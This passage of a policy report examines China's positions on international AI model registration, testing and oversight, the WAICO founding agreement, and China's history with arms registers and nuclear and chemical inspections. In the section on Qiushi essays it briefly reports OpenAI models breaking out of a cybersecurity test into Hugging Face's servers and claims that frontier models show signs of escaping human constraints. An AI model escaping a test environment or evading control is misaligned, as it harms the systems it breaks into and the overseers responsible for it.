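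China sent the same UN commission two documents from 2024 that describe responsibility for testing differently. The Shanghai Declaration, from that year's conference, encouraged countries to set up testing systems "in light of their national conditions", which would leave each government in charge. In a capacity-building plan two months later, China supported "global, interoperable" frameworks for assessing risk under the UN. Interoperable systems are separate systems that can work together, so this plan may also rely on national testing.

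The English version of the plan also proposes "joint risk assessment on AI R&D and applications", which, taken literally, would cover research models that China's own filing rules exempt. However, the Chinese verb, *yanpan*, means to study something and form a judgement, which officials could do in a meeting without examining any models.

The Initiative, the oldest of these texts, contains the boldest clause, in which China supported discussions at the UN about establishing "an international institution to govern AI". China promised to support only the discussions, and it left the clause out of the Action Plan. There it backed two more modest UN bodies, an independent scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Neither body's role, as Guterres described it to the Security Council in November 2026, is regulatory. Xinhua reported him as saying that the panel gives all countries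 the same evidence and the dialogue gives each of them a voice.

Other parts of the Action Plan are more practical. China proposed sharing information about AI threats, which belongs to the second step of oversight, reports by governments. It also proposed platforms through which countries would recognise each other's safety assessments, an idea Xue Lan took up in 2026. But the plan lists these platforms among ways for leading AI countries to help developing ones, so China may not have meant them as a check on its own models.

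Xi's specific promises in 2026 all concerned development, among them 5,000 training places for people from developing countries and a weather warning system for 30 countries. On oversight, Xi asked governments to coordinate their strategies, rules and standards and form a consensus-based framework "at an early date". TC260 included nearly the same request in version 3.0 of the Framework two months later.

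### From cyber sovereignty to digital sovereignty

The position paper's language on sovereignty comes from an older Chinese doctrine about the internet. *网络主权：理论与实践* (2023), by Wuhan University and other Chinese institutions, presents cyber sovereignty as the latest stage in a long history. In this account, sovereignty was mainly about land in the agricultural age, then expanded to the sea and air in the industrial age and to cyberspace in the information age.

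China gave the doctrine a more legal form in *中方关于网络主权的立场*, a statement to a UN working group on information security. It defined cyber sovereignty as a state's supreme authority at home, and independence abroad, over the network facilities, users, conduct and data on its territory. Four rights follow:

- Independence: a state chooses its own path, governance model and public policies online, without outside interference.
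- Equality: it takes part in international governance on equal terms and helps to make the rules.
- Jurisdiction: it legislates, administers and judges, including in some cases abroad that have a real and sufficient connection to it.
- Defence: it builds up its own cybersecurity and protects its interests within the limits of the UN Charter.

The CAC's filing system is an ordinary use of the right of jurisdiction. That right would also cover the servers that hold a Chinese developer's model weights, so a foreign inspector would need China's permission to examine them.

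The doctrine of cyber sovereignty then spread beyond networks. While UN members were preparing the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, China asked them in *中国关于全球数字治理有关问题的立场* to respect cyber sovereignty and each country's choice of digital development path. In *人工智能治理中的技术自主权*, the jurist Zhao Jingwu (2025) argued that cyber sovereignty could cover AI as a right of "technological autonomy". In Zhao's account, this right lets a country manage its own technology, make its own decisions about cooperation, and retaliate in kind.

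The Foreign Ministry announced the new term "digital sovereignty" in July 2026. Its spokesperson Lin Jian called it "another important principle after cyber sovereignty", according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on China Releasing the Position Paper* (2026). Cyber sovereignty already included a country's right to choose its own path. The position paper adds the right to choose "AI technologies, products, and services" and the demand that nobody force a country to take sides.

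That addition makes digital sovereignty partly an argument about trade. A government could cite it when under American pressure to avoid Chinese models, or after losing access to American ones. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) recounts in *A view from DC* that in 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its latest models, then reversed the order. He thinks China's offer of open models and control over one's own infrastructure appeals to poorer countries, but questions how much autonomy they will gain by depending on Chinese technology instead.

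Chinese scholars also stress access. Xin Yanyan of a Fudan University AI governance centre told China Daily that the practical value of digital sovereignty lies in removing "small yard, high fence" barriers, the American term for tight controls on a few key technologies (*China's cyber governance stance hailed*, 2026). She added that efforts to align AI with human values should not impose a single ideological template.

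This definition does not rule out reporting models to an international body, because a country can choose its own technology and still tell others what it has built. The older right of independence is a bigger obstacle, because a government could describe almost any unwelcome question about its AI policy as outside interference.

### State, private and "small-circle" governance

In the position paper, the ministry says private companies should not replace states in making rules, "small-circle governance" should not replace international governance, and no country should impose its rules on others. In Chinese diplomacy, a "small circle" is a closed group of like-minded countries that acts outside the UN.

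These distinctions affect the design of a register. China could object to a register run by the leading AI companies as private governance, to one run by the United States and its allies as a "small circle", and to an American law requiring Chinese developers to report to Washington as unilateral. A UN register to which governments reported would avoid all three objections, although China might still dislike what it had to report.

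In practice, China has been flexible about small circles of countries. In November 2023 it signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks with about thirty other governments, at a summit Britain organised outside the UN. The World AI Cooperation Organization also began with only 29 signatories. Zweifel-Keegan sees it as an apparent response to Pax Silica, an American-led group on chip and mineral supply chains that has 24 signatories. China would presumably answer that its organization is open to others and gives developing countries a voice. However, the position paper doesn't specify how large or open a group must be to count as international.

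### The call for a global testing system

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asks countries to work towards global standards for testing large models and rating their risk, along with a system for doing so. This is the most promising clause for international registration. It is part of a single sentence that also calls for AI to be a shield for cybersecurity and not a tool of hegemony.

China submitted the paper to a new UN forum on the security of information technology, which held its first full meeting in New York from 20 to 24 July. *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026) reports that the ministry's coordinator for cyber and digital affairs presented it there. This setting suggests that the officials who wrote the clause may have been thinking mainly about models that can hack.

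Whether the clause fits with digital sovereignty depends on what "system" means. Suppose a Chinese company finishes an open-weight model that can break into the software of power grids, and governments have already agreed on a common test for such abilities. These are some ways the system might work:

| Arrangement | What happens to the model | Fit with digital sovereignty |
|---|---|---|
| Common test, national examiner | A Chinese agency tests it and decides alone what to do | Easy |
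| Recognition of results | Brazil accepts the Chinese grade, then decides whether to allow the model | Easy |
| Shared results | The Chinese agency sends the grade to a UN body | Possible, if China has agreed to the duty |
| Outside testing | Foreign evaluators run the test themselves | Difficult without China's consent |
| Binding decision | A UN body forbids the company to release the model | Conflicts with each country's right to choose its path |

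Supporters of international registration could reply that even the last rows of the table are compatible with sovereignty, because states exercise sovereignty when they sign treaties. China's own doctrine supports this argument, because its right of equality includes making international rules together. The position paper objects to rules that one country imposes, not to rules that everyone has accepted.

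This is a good legal argument, but it isn't evidence of what China would sign. In the Initiative, China asked for decisions by consensus, a gradual approach and "full respect for differences in policies and practices". If decisions required consensus, China could block any duty it disliked. It could also accept a testing system and later say that whether to act on a bad result was a matter for its own policy.

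For countries that import AI, sovereignty and testing might support each other. A health ministry in Kenya can't make much of an independent choice between an American and a Chinese model if it knows only what the two companies tell it. A common risk grade would help, and the burden of testing would fall mainly on the countries that export models. Since China is one of them, a sincere Chinese proposal for common testing would expose its own companies to scrutiny.

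The clause also does not specify what the test would measure. China's own filing standard, for instance, has no test for hacking ability. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, argue that Beijing has seen model safety primarily as a matter of regime security and that its international proposals promote those preferences abroad. They expect the spread of Chinese standards to help Chinese exporters and raise costs for American companies.

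If they are right, China is quite willing to have international standards, as long as it has a large part in writing them. That would count against the view that Chinese officials accept no oversight beyond the state. But China could help write standards without letting others check whether it meets them.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that warns of human extinction from advanced AI, is more hopeful. Its *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements by Chinese leaders and scientists as evidence that China wants to coordinate. In one from 2023, Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, asked the Security Council for evaluation of AI throughout its life cycle, so that people could "press the stop button at critical moments".

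The statement is a useful sign of interest, because evaluation across the life cycle would go beyond China's filing rules. But MIRI's selection is one-sided. MIRI quotes the Initiative's support for discussing an international institution and leaves out the clauses on sovereignty. None of the statements it collects commits China to letting outsiders test its models.

### Calls to slow down

Chinese officials had to respond to more concrete ideas in the autumn of 2026. On the weekend before 14 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI called on AI companies to slow frontier development. Amodei also argued that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger American national security.

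Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun first answered on 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper good governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). The next day, in the milder answer that cited the new Framework, he also said that governments should promptly strengthen safeguards to keep AI from getting out of control, and that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone, Xinhua reported. He didn't say whether China would slow down.

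Guo's tone changed because the first day's answer was a reply to American executives, one of whom had presented China as the threat, while the second day's was a reply to a reporter who had asked how China itself assessed the risks. Guo did not offer to limit or report anything in either answer.

### The Qiushi essay

The November essay in the Party journal *Qiushi* contains a stronger argument for international action than any of the four official texts. Its author, under the byline Qing Yuan, writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and could develop goals at odds with human expectations. Cyberattacks and deepfakes also cross borders quickly. The author concludes that no country can contain such risks alone.

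In July, after OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the servers of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, the journal's website had already published *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026) under the byline Zhong Yan. Zhong called the incident an example of what happens when the United States pays too little attention to safety. Zhong wanted clear limits on what AI agents may decide and records that let people trace what they did, but didn't ask for anyone to report such incidents to other governments.

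Qing Yuan's essay is unusually frank about what has gone wrong with global governance. Qing Yuan writes that countries have no basis for recognising each other's algorithm audits or risk grades, and that officials struggle to turn agreed principles into law. Qing Yuan blames part of this on "individual countries" that impose export controls and form small circles outside the UN, and says the resulting distrust has held back joint risk assessment.

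The proposed measures are much weaker than the author's account of the problem. In the extract that *Qiushi*'s website published on 27 November, the author calls on governments to respect each state's right to choose its governance model and not to push a single regulatory template. The author also wants them to set red lines, make their rules more interoperable, and hold long-term talks on difficult subjects such as autonomous weapons.

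Practical cooperation would start in "low-sensitivity" fields such as climate warnings, public health monitoring, disaster relief and everyday public services, to build trust before trying harder projects. This is a reasonable approach between rivals, and many arms control agreements also began modestly. But a register of advanced models is among the most sensitive forms of AI cooperation, so under this plan it could arrive after the danger that the author describes.

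### France and the United Nations

China did not join the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November. The six countries and ten companies that signed it promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). China may have stayed out because the agreement has features of both the private and the small-circle governance that it criticises. But the United States, Google and Meta didn't sign either, so China's absence is weak evidence about its own position.

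Guterres's proposal is a better test because it comes from the UN. He made it on 23 November at an AI safety summit in Barbados, where participants also wanted an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Xinhua reported his one-year deadline but included no Chinese comment. The closest known thing to an official reply is Ambassador Fu Cong's general appeal for unity in the Security Council the next day.

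Much of what Guterres wants has a counterpart in the Chinese texts. His common baselines resemble the position paper's global standards, and his common methods for evaluating risks resemble its testing system. His request for openness about incidents is close to the Action Plan's proposal to share threat information. But he also wants independent oversight and common methods for verifying risks, and the four texts contain neither.

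China's own work with the UN that year tended to focus on development. In August, the Foreign Ministry and the UN held a dialogue in Xi'an on AI and human development, according to Xinhua's *China, UN co-host dialogue on AI, human development* (2026).

### Talks with the United States

China's talks with the United States produced a proposal closer to a duty to report. Before the talks, the United States wanted to discuss cooperation on monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI (Reuters, *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks*, 2026). By 21 September, the two sides had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threatened national security (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026).

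During Xi's state visit a few days later, the two governments agreed to set up a regular AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical, though the White House calls the technology "Super Intelligence". Neither quoted passage mentions registration, testing or verification. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

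An incident channel belongs to the second step of oversight if governments have to use it, but the announcements don't specify what counts as an incident or whether either side must report one. If the Hugging Face break-in had hit a Chinese company, Washington could have used the channel to explain what had happened. With a register, Beijing might have known beforehand that OpenAI was testing a model with strong hacking skills. Neither government is likely to offer the other that kind of advance notice soon.

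China and the United States held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade consultations, and China's Commerce Ministry announced it, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade officials are more used to negotiating over tariffs and chips than examining AI models. The next round was due in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), but it is unclear whether it took place.

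### The five questions for the official proposals

| Question | Closest wording in the four texts | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report? | All parties should share information about AI threats (Action Plan) | Any duty on a developer or state to report a model |
| To whom? | The UN is the main channel (Action Plan) | Any body that would receive reports |
| What triggers the duty? | Risk levels (Initiative, position paper) | A threshold, or a stage of development at which testing begins |
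| Who checks? | Countries should promote a global testing system (position paper) | Who runs the tests, and whether outsiders may repeat them |
| What follows from failure? | Accountability mechanisms for AI ethics (Initiative) | Any penalty for a state or company |

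## The World AI Cooperation Organization agreement

China's official proposals show what it asks of other governments. The agreement that founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is better evidence of what China wants from an AI institution, because China proposed the organization, invited the signatories and will host the headquarters in Shanghai. In a commentary on the agreement, the international lawyer Konstantinos Magliveras describes WAICO as a project that one state devised and has so far carried out. Other governments may have won some changes to the text, but they had little time. Premier Li Qiang first proposed the organization in July 2025, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, and the agreement was signed less than a year later.

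### Members and ratifications

Most of the members are developing countries. The 29 that signed on 16 July 2026 include Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Pakistan, Russia and South Africa. Representatives of Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC adds Dominica, Georgia and Tanzania, for a total of 37. By 9 November the Foreign Ministry counted 38 founding members, according to Xinhua, which did not name the newest.

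SESEC's list does not include the United States, Britain, India, Japan or any member of the European Union. China is the only listed country with leading AI developers, so a register kept by WAICO would mostly record Chinese models. Beijing would have little reason to accept such one-sided disclosure unless other AI powers joined or made similar reports elsewhere.

Joining the organization doesn't seem to prevent a country from accepting other AI rules. Georgia had already signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights. The European Union ratified that convention on 15 May 2026, although Magliveras writes that nobody has ratified it.

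The WAICO agreement enters into force only after three states ratify it, though Chinese diplomats count signatories as members. China's legislature voted to ratify on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Xinhua published the full decision, which is a single sentence and contains no reservation. Three days later, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China had been the first to ratify, and said states were still preparing to set up the organization. The agreement probably needed two more ratifications at that point before the organization could legally begin work.

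### Purposes and functions

According to Magliveras's summary, Article 2 sets out four purposes: to develop human-centred AI that is available to all, cooperate in an open and non-discriminatory environment, narrow the gap in access to AI, and deal with its risks together. The first three are mainly about development and access, and the last covers safety.

Article 3 turns the purposes into more specific functions:

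- matching members that need AI products and services with members that can supply them
- helping members build up their own AI capacity
- aligning development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and sharing good practice
- cooperating on science and on open-source AI
- promoting global AI governance and bringing it closer to the work of the UN
- cooperating with other international organizations

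The first function is partly commercial. If a ministry in Zambia wants a system for reading X-rays, WAICO could help it find a supplier, which would often be Chinese.

Article 3 also limits WAICO to civilian AI. This probably makes the organization easier to join, but it would leave a large gap in any future register. A model that finds flaws in software can help a hospital protect its network or help an army attack one, and Magliveras mentions no definition that would settle whether such a model counts as civilian. A government could keep a powerful model outside WAICO's scope by assigning it to a military laboratory.

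### What the agreement leaves out

None of these functions involves keeping a register of models, receiving reports about them, testing them or inspecting their developers. Magliveras describes no such duty elsewhere in the agreement, and no sanctions for a member that ignores a decision. Magliveras doesn't discuss every article and may have left out a minor obligation, but an international lawyer would be unlikely to omit a power to inspect or punish.

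Official summaries give the same impression. China Daily's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) says the organization will promote cooperation and governance and ensure that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe, and equitable direction". The article mentions no means of enforcement. WAICO therefore seems to reach only common standards, the first of the five steps of oversight. The body that the IDAIS scientists proposed in Venice would have gone further by checking that each state kept a register.

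China apparently did not use its influence over the agreement's design to include a reporting duty, even though most of the governments involved were friendly to it. This is evidence that such a duty was not a priority for China. It is weaker evidence that China would reject one, since many of the members have few AI regulators and a demanding treaty might have kept them from joining. Founding treaties also often leave detailed obligations to later agreements.

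### The Council and its votes

WAICO has two organs, a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council meets in plenary session every year and elects a chairperson, taking geographical balance into account. Magliveras finds nothing in the agreement about the chairperson's powers and expects the Council's rules of procedure to define them.

The Council can make a decision only if at least two-thirds of all members attend. The members first try to reach consensus. If they have exhausted every effort and still disagree, a two-thirds majority of the members "present and voting" is enough.

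The World Trade Organization (WTO) also decides by consensus, with voting as a fallback. According to South Centre's *WTO Reform Proposals on Decision Making* (2026), a decision has consensus if no member present formally objects. WTO members almost never vote. If WAICO develops the same habit, one government could hold up a decision for years, even though the rules allow a vote.

The table shows how many votes a proposal needs if the members do vote and nobody abstains.

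| Members of WAICO | Must attend | Votes needed if only that many attend | Votes needed if all attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

A decision among the 29 original signatories needs at least 14 votes, one more than Magliveras calculates. Two-thirds of 29 is 19.33, so 20 members must attend. Two-thirds of 20 is 13.33, so 14 must vote in favour.

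Abstentions can lower the number of votes needed for a decision. The treaty of the Global Green Growth Institute, another intergovernmental body, defines members "present and voting" as those that cast a vote for or against. If WAICO uses the same definition, a member that abstains still counts towards attendance but not towards the majority. With 20 members present and one abstention, 13 of the 19 votes cast are enough, as Magliveras wrote. Five abstentions would reduce the number needed to ten, and eleven abstentions would reduce it to six.

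Magliveras also worries that just after three states have ratified, two members could hold a meeting and one could decide alone. One could do so only if the other abstained, but the worry is still reasonable because two governments could adopt the rules of procedure and the first budget before most signatories had a vote.

On paper, this voting system gives China no veto. If all 38 members voted, it would take 13 of them to block a proposal, so China would need 12 allies. China's acceptance of this rule is a little surprising, since its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 called for decisions by consensus.

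The concession may be small, because China is unlikely to lose many votes in an organization that it founded and hosts. Its significance also depends heavily on whether the Council can impose duties on members or only choose projects and approve budgets. Magliveras doesn't identify an article that gives the Council power to impose duties.

### Funding and withdrawal

Members pay annual contributions on a scale that the Council sets. The scale starts from the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that coordinates international mail, which has ten classes plus one for the least developed countries. The Council may also consider a country's level of development and ability to pay.

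WAICO can also accept money from other governments, international organizations, companies and individuals. The Council must approve these contributions, which may not distort the organization's purposes. This condition would become important if WAICO ever assessed AI models, because a developer could be paying the body that judged its products.

The agreement also allows income from cooperative projects, which Magliveras takes to mean that WAICO could sell services to members and non-members. These could include model testing, which a government without its own laboratory might want to buy. But a government that pays for a test can choose which models to submit, whereas an inspector would make that choice itself.

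A member can leave by giving at least one year's written notice, but it must still meet its existing obligations, such as unpaid contributions.

### How WAICO could support a common filing form

The WAICO function most relevant to international registration is aligning rules and standards. Suppose Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya each require safety documents from companies that offer chatbots. A company active in all three would have to prepare three different sets. The WAICO Council can create working groups, and it could ask one to design a shared form with the developer's name, the model's purpose and its test results. Each government could then adopt the form by changing its own rules.

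Later steps would need progressively more from the members:

| Step | Basis in Article 3 | What else it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Members use the same form | Aligning rules and standards | A working group, and domestic rules in each country |
| Members accept each other's filings | Making rules work together | Trust in foreign regulators |
| Members send copies to the Secretariat | None of the listed functions clearly covers it | Probably a new agreement |
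| The Secretariat checks the copies | None | New powers, expert staff and access to models |

International registration would begin only at the third step. Members could use the same form for many years without reaching that step, since each would have the convenience of common paperwork while keeping its files in its own country.

China could easily provide the first draft, as it already has filing templates and a national testing standard. SESEC points out that most members have limited technological capabilities, which would make a ready-made form attractive. Members would have to change the content, though. A regulator in Nairobi would not need test questions about China's political system, but it could still use question banks with minimum pass marks.

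Chinese filing doesn't cover models that developers never offer to the public, so a working group interested in dangerous capabilities would also have to extend the form to include them.

### A development forum or a future rule-maker

WAICO's stated priorities are mostly about development. SESEC lists capacity building first, then matching supply with demand, then support for the UN. In November, Guo promised to focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South, and did not mention supervising models.

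Capacity building can spread rules as well as skills. An official who learns to regulate AI on a Chinese-run course, using Chinese forms, may later write similar rules at home, even if no treaty requires it. SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad, and leaves open whether it will lead to pluralism or to countries adopting Chinese-led standards in practice.

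RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), an announcement by a communications body of former Soviet states, calls WAICO a step towards "balanced rules of the game" that take account of countries still building their digital capacity. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping the future of AI.

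Magliveras makes the more detailed case that WAICO could become a rule-maker. UN bodies have not produced binding AI rules, which leaves room for WAICO. Magliveras thinks WAICO might issue binding principles and guidelines without another treaty. The UN would find these hard to ignore if it later drafted its own legal instrument.

Moving from guidelines to binding law is the weak point, because an international organization can normally bind its members only where they have agreed to give it that power, in the founding treaty or later. Members that disliked a new rule could also leave after a year, and the rule would not bind the United States or other countries outside the organization.

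For the next few years, WAICO therefore seems more likely to be a forum for development and technical standards. It could still become influential in that role, because exporters tend to follow a standard that dozens of customers use. But that influence would not give it a register, and China could help write rules for 38 countries while continuing to file its own models only with the CAC.

UN support might help the organization grow. Guterres attended the signing, called WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 Initiative, and said every nation needs a seat at the table. But the agreement doesn't appear to provide the independent oversight he has since called for.

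### The five questions for the agreement

Nobody has to report an AI model under the provisions that Magliveras describes. The members' clearest duty is to pay their contributions.

The agreement does not require reports at any level of capability, computing power or public use. If members agreed to report, the Secretariat would be the natural place to send the reports, but its present task is to carry out the Council's decisions.

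WAICO has no inspectors or evaluators to check a developer's statements. The Council could set up a technical group, but the group would still need the members' consent to examine a model.

The commentary mentions no penalty for a government that disregards WAICO's standards. A government that leaves the organization must still pay what it owes.

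## China's record with international registers and inspections

No international body collects reports on AI models, so China has never had to decide whether to submit them. It has faced that decision for tanks, nuclear reactors and chemical plants, and it takes part in the UN's arms register, nuclear safeguards and chemical weapons inspections. Chinese officials therefore accept some outside oversight, though the terms differ greatly among the three.

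### The UN Register of Conventional Arms

The UN General Assembly created the UN Register of Conventional Arms in December 1991 by 150 votes to none. The voting record, *Transparency in armaments* (UN General Assembly, 1991), shows no vote by China. Each year the UN asks governments how many major weapons they exported and imported, and to or from which countries. The Register covers seven categories, from battle tanks to missiles, and small arms were added later. Reporting is voluntary, but UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, estimates that the Register captures around 90 percent of the global arms trade by volume.

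China reported to the UN Register of Conventional Arms for the register's first five years, starting in 1993. Chalmers and Greene (1999), in *The UN Register of Conventional Arms*, recall that China regularly complained that the requirements were almost too burdensome and might even threaten its national security. They also list China among the main holdouts against naming the types of weapons transferred rather than giving only the numbers.

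China left the UN arms register because the United States had begun listing arms deliveries to Taiwan in a footnote to its report. In 1997 China asked the UN to delete such entries, but the UN replied that it printed reports as it received them and took no position on any territory's status. The next American footnote listed 30 tanks, 60 F-16 fighters, nine attack helicopters and 248 missiles.

China sent no report to the UN Register of Conventional Arms in 1998. According to the verbatim record in the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 24th Meeting* (1998), China's delegate said on 5 November that the Register covered lawful transfers between sovereign states and that Taiwan was a province of China. He said the United States had entered transfers to Taiwan for three consecutive years since 1996, while Chalmers and Greene count two years. Nobody seems to dispute that these entries were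 the reason China did not report, and Chalmers and Greene stress that the Register's demands for openness had nothing to do with it.

China objects to all arms sales to Taiwan, but it stopped participating in the UN Register of Conventional Arms because the United States had reported its sales there. France delivered an estimated 24 Mirage fighters and three frigates to Taiwan in 1997 and left them out of its report, and China did not leave the Register over those deliveries. This helps to show that China was objecting to the sales being listed in the Register.

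The United States kept listing its deliveries to Taiwan after China left, including 355 weapons for 1998, according to the Arms Control Association, an American research group. In the summer of 2006 Washington agreed to leave Taiwan out of future reports, as China had asked. China announced its return on 3 September 2007, in its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokeswoman Jiang Yu's Remarks* (2007), and said it was returning because the United States had stopped listing Taiwan. Its first new report covered 2006, so it had skipped nine years of transfers.

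The 1998 meeting also gave some evidence that China is wary of international registers that expand. China abstained on a paragraph asking for experts to study the Register's further development, and its delegate said China still had "different views" on this. A later account by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *UN Register of Conventional Arms* (2011), says that China took part in all the expert groups on the Register. China apparently wanted to be present when others revised the form.

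China reported exporting 387 weapons in 2006, 120 in 2007 and 26 in 2008, according to Arms Control Association's *Arms Exports Fell in 2008, UN Data Say*. Paul Holtom of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) said China's low figure was one of several that might reflect national interpretations of what counts as a transfer. Nobody inspects what governments report, so the only real check is to compare an exporter's report with the importer's. When China withheld its figures for 1997, Pakistan's report showed eight missiles and launchers from China.

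China has since accepted a binding duty to report arms transfers. It joined the Arms Trade Treaty in 2020, and *Ten Years of ATT Reporting* (Stohl and Bramlett 2025) finds that it has submitted every report it owed. Only 44 percent of the reports due for 2024 arrived on time, including China's. But all of China's reports have been private, so only the treaty's secretariat and other members, which do not include the United States, can read them. China published its 2024 exports of major weapons through the UN Register, so it may be keeping its treaty reports private to protect information that only the treaty requires, such as small arms transfers. Stohl and Bramlett raise that possibility about countries that report privately in general, but do not settle it.

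China needed little new administration to report to the Register, because a few state-owned companies sold its weapons and the government already approved their exports. It issued formal regulations on arms exports only in 1997, the year of its fifth report. Because China gained little from taking part except some credit for openness, leaving was perhaps easier.

### Nuclear safeguards

Safeguards are the accounting checks and inspections the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to verify that nuclear material meant for peaceful use doesn't end up in weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, but it doesn't require this of China or the other four nuclear powers it recognises. Inspectors look for signs that a country is building nuclear weapons, which these five already have.

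All five recognized nuclear-weapon states have voluntarily opened some civilian sites to inspection, partly to reassure other countries that their industries would not be the only ones disadvantaged by inspections. China was the last to do so. In September 1985, a year after China joined the IAEA, its delegate surprised the agency's annual conference by offering "some of its civilian nuclear installations" for inspection "at an appropriate time", according to the Los Angeles Times article *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection*. A later account by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs omits the word "some".

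China and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) signed an agreement on inspections in China on 20 September 1988, and it took effect on 18 September 1989. China agreed to these inspections before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1992, and the treaty doesn't require China to accept them.

China's safeguards agreement with the IAEA is generous to China. China lists the civilian facilities eligible for inspection and can change the list, and the agency chooses which of them to inspect. The agency cannot inspect the weapons programme. By 2004 China had listed nine facilities. The IAEA has inspected sites including the first power reactor at Qinshan, a small high-temperature reactor near Beijing and a Russian-supplied enrichment plant in Shaanxi.

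In December 1998 China also signed an additional protocol, a supplement that in most countries gives inspectors more information and wider access. It took effect in March 2002, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Safeguards* (2010) says that China was the first nuclear-weapon state to complete the domestic procedures for one. The Chinese version is narrower than most. A Chinese policy statement reproduced in Nautilus Institute's *Arms Control and Disarmament* describes it as a promise to report China's nuclear cooperation with states that have no nuclear weapons. Those reports help the IAEA find secret programmes in other countries but provide much less information about China.

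China's domestic and international controls on nuclear materials developed together. The State Council issued rules on licensing and accounting for these materials in 1987, after China had made its offer but before it signed the agreement. The rules also had domestic purposes, such as preventing theft.

China probably wanted nuclear trade in return. It had signed a cooperation agreement with the United States in July 1985, two months before the offer to the IAEA, but Washington didn't put it into effect until 1998. By then China had promised not to help foreign nuclear facilities that weren't under IAEA safeguards, and had joined a committee of nuclear exporters. In 2004 it entered the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the main club of countries that sell nuclear technology.

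Taiwan caused less trouble in nuclear inspections than in the arms register. After Beijing took over China's UN seat in 1971, Taiwan made a separate agreement with the United States and the IAEA to keep following the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to NTI, an American security organisation. China joined the IAEA in 1984, while that agreement was still in force. So Beijing can accept international oversight of Taiwan, as long as nobody presents Taiwan as a state.

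### Chemical weapons inspections

Foreign inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague also visit ordinary Chinese factories to check compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention. These visits are strong evidence that China accepts some oversight from outside its own state. China signed the Convention in January 1993 and was a member when it took effect in April 1997.

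Many ingredients of chemical weapons are also used to make dyes, pesticides and medicines, so the Chemical Weapons Convention covers civilian industry. A Chinese company reports the relevant chemicals it produces or uses to its provincial authority. The provincial authority passes the information to the national authority, now part of the industry ministry, which includes it in China's yearly declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). An AI company's filing follows much the same route from the province to Beijing, but it is not sent on to an international body.

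The duties depend on the chemical and the quantity. These are the main thresholds for production:

| Type of chemical | Declare above | Routine inspection possible above | Minimum notice | Normal maximum visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most "Schedule 2" chemicals, such as thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas and some inks | 1 tonne a year | 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| "Schedule 3" chemicals, such as thionyl chloride, used in pesticides and nerve agents | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
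| Most other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes in total | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

Suppose a factory in Jiangsu makes 150 tonnes of thionyl chloride a year. It has to declare this production but isn't subject to routine inspections. If production rises to 250 tonnes, the OPCW can send a team to compare the plant and its records with the declaration and look for signs of the most dangerous chemicals.

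The Convention limits how intrusive the inspections can be. It caps visits to plants in the last two rows at 20 per country per year, with a lower limit for countries with few sites. In a country with 1,000 such plants, each plant would be visited, on average, at most once every 50 years. A government can also reject individual inspectors in advance.

China built its domestic system for controlling chemicals for the Chemical Weapons Convention, whereas its domestic AI system came before an international one. The State Council issued its regulations on controlled chemicals in December 1995, after China had signed the Convention but before it took effect. The regulations divide chemicals into four categories that closely follow the Convention's own, and require companies to report their data and accept government checks.

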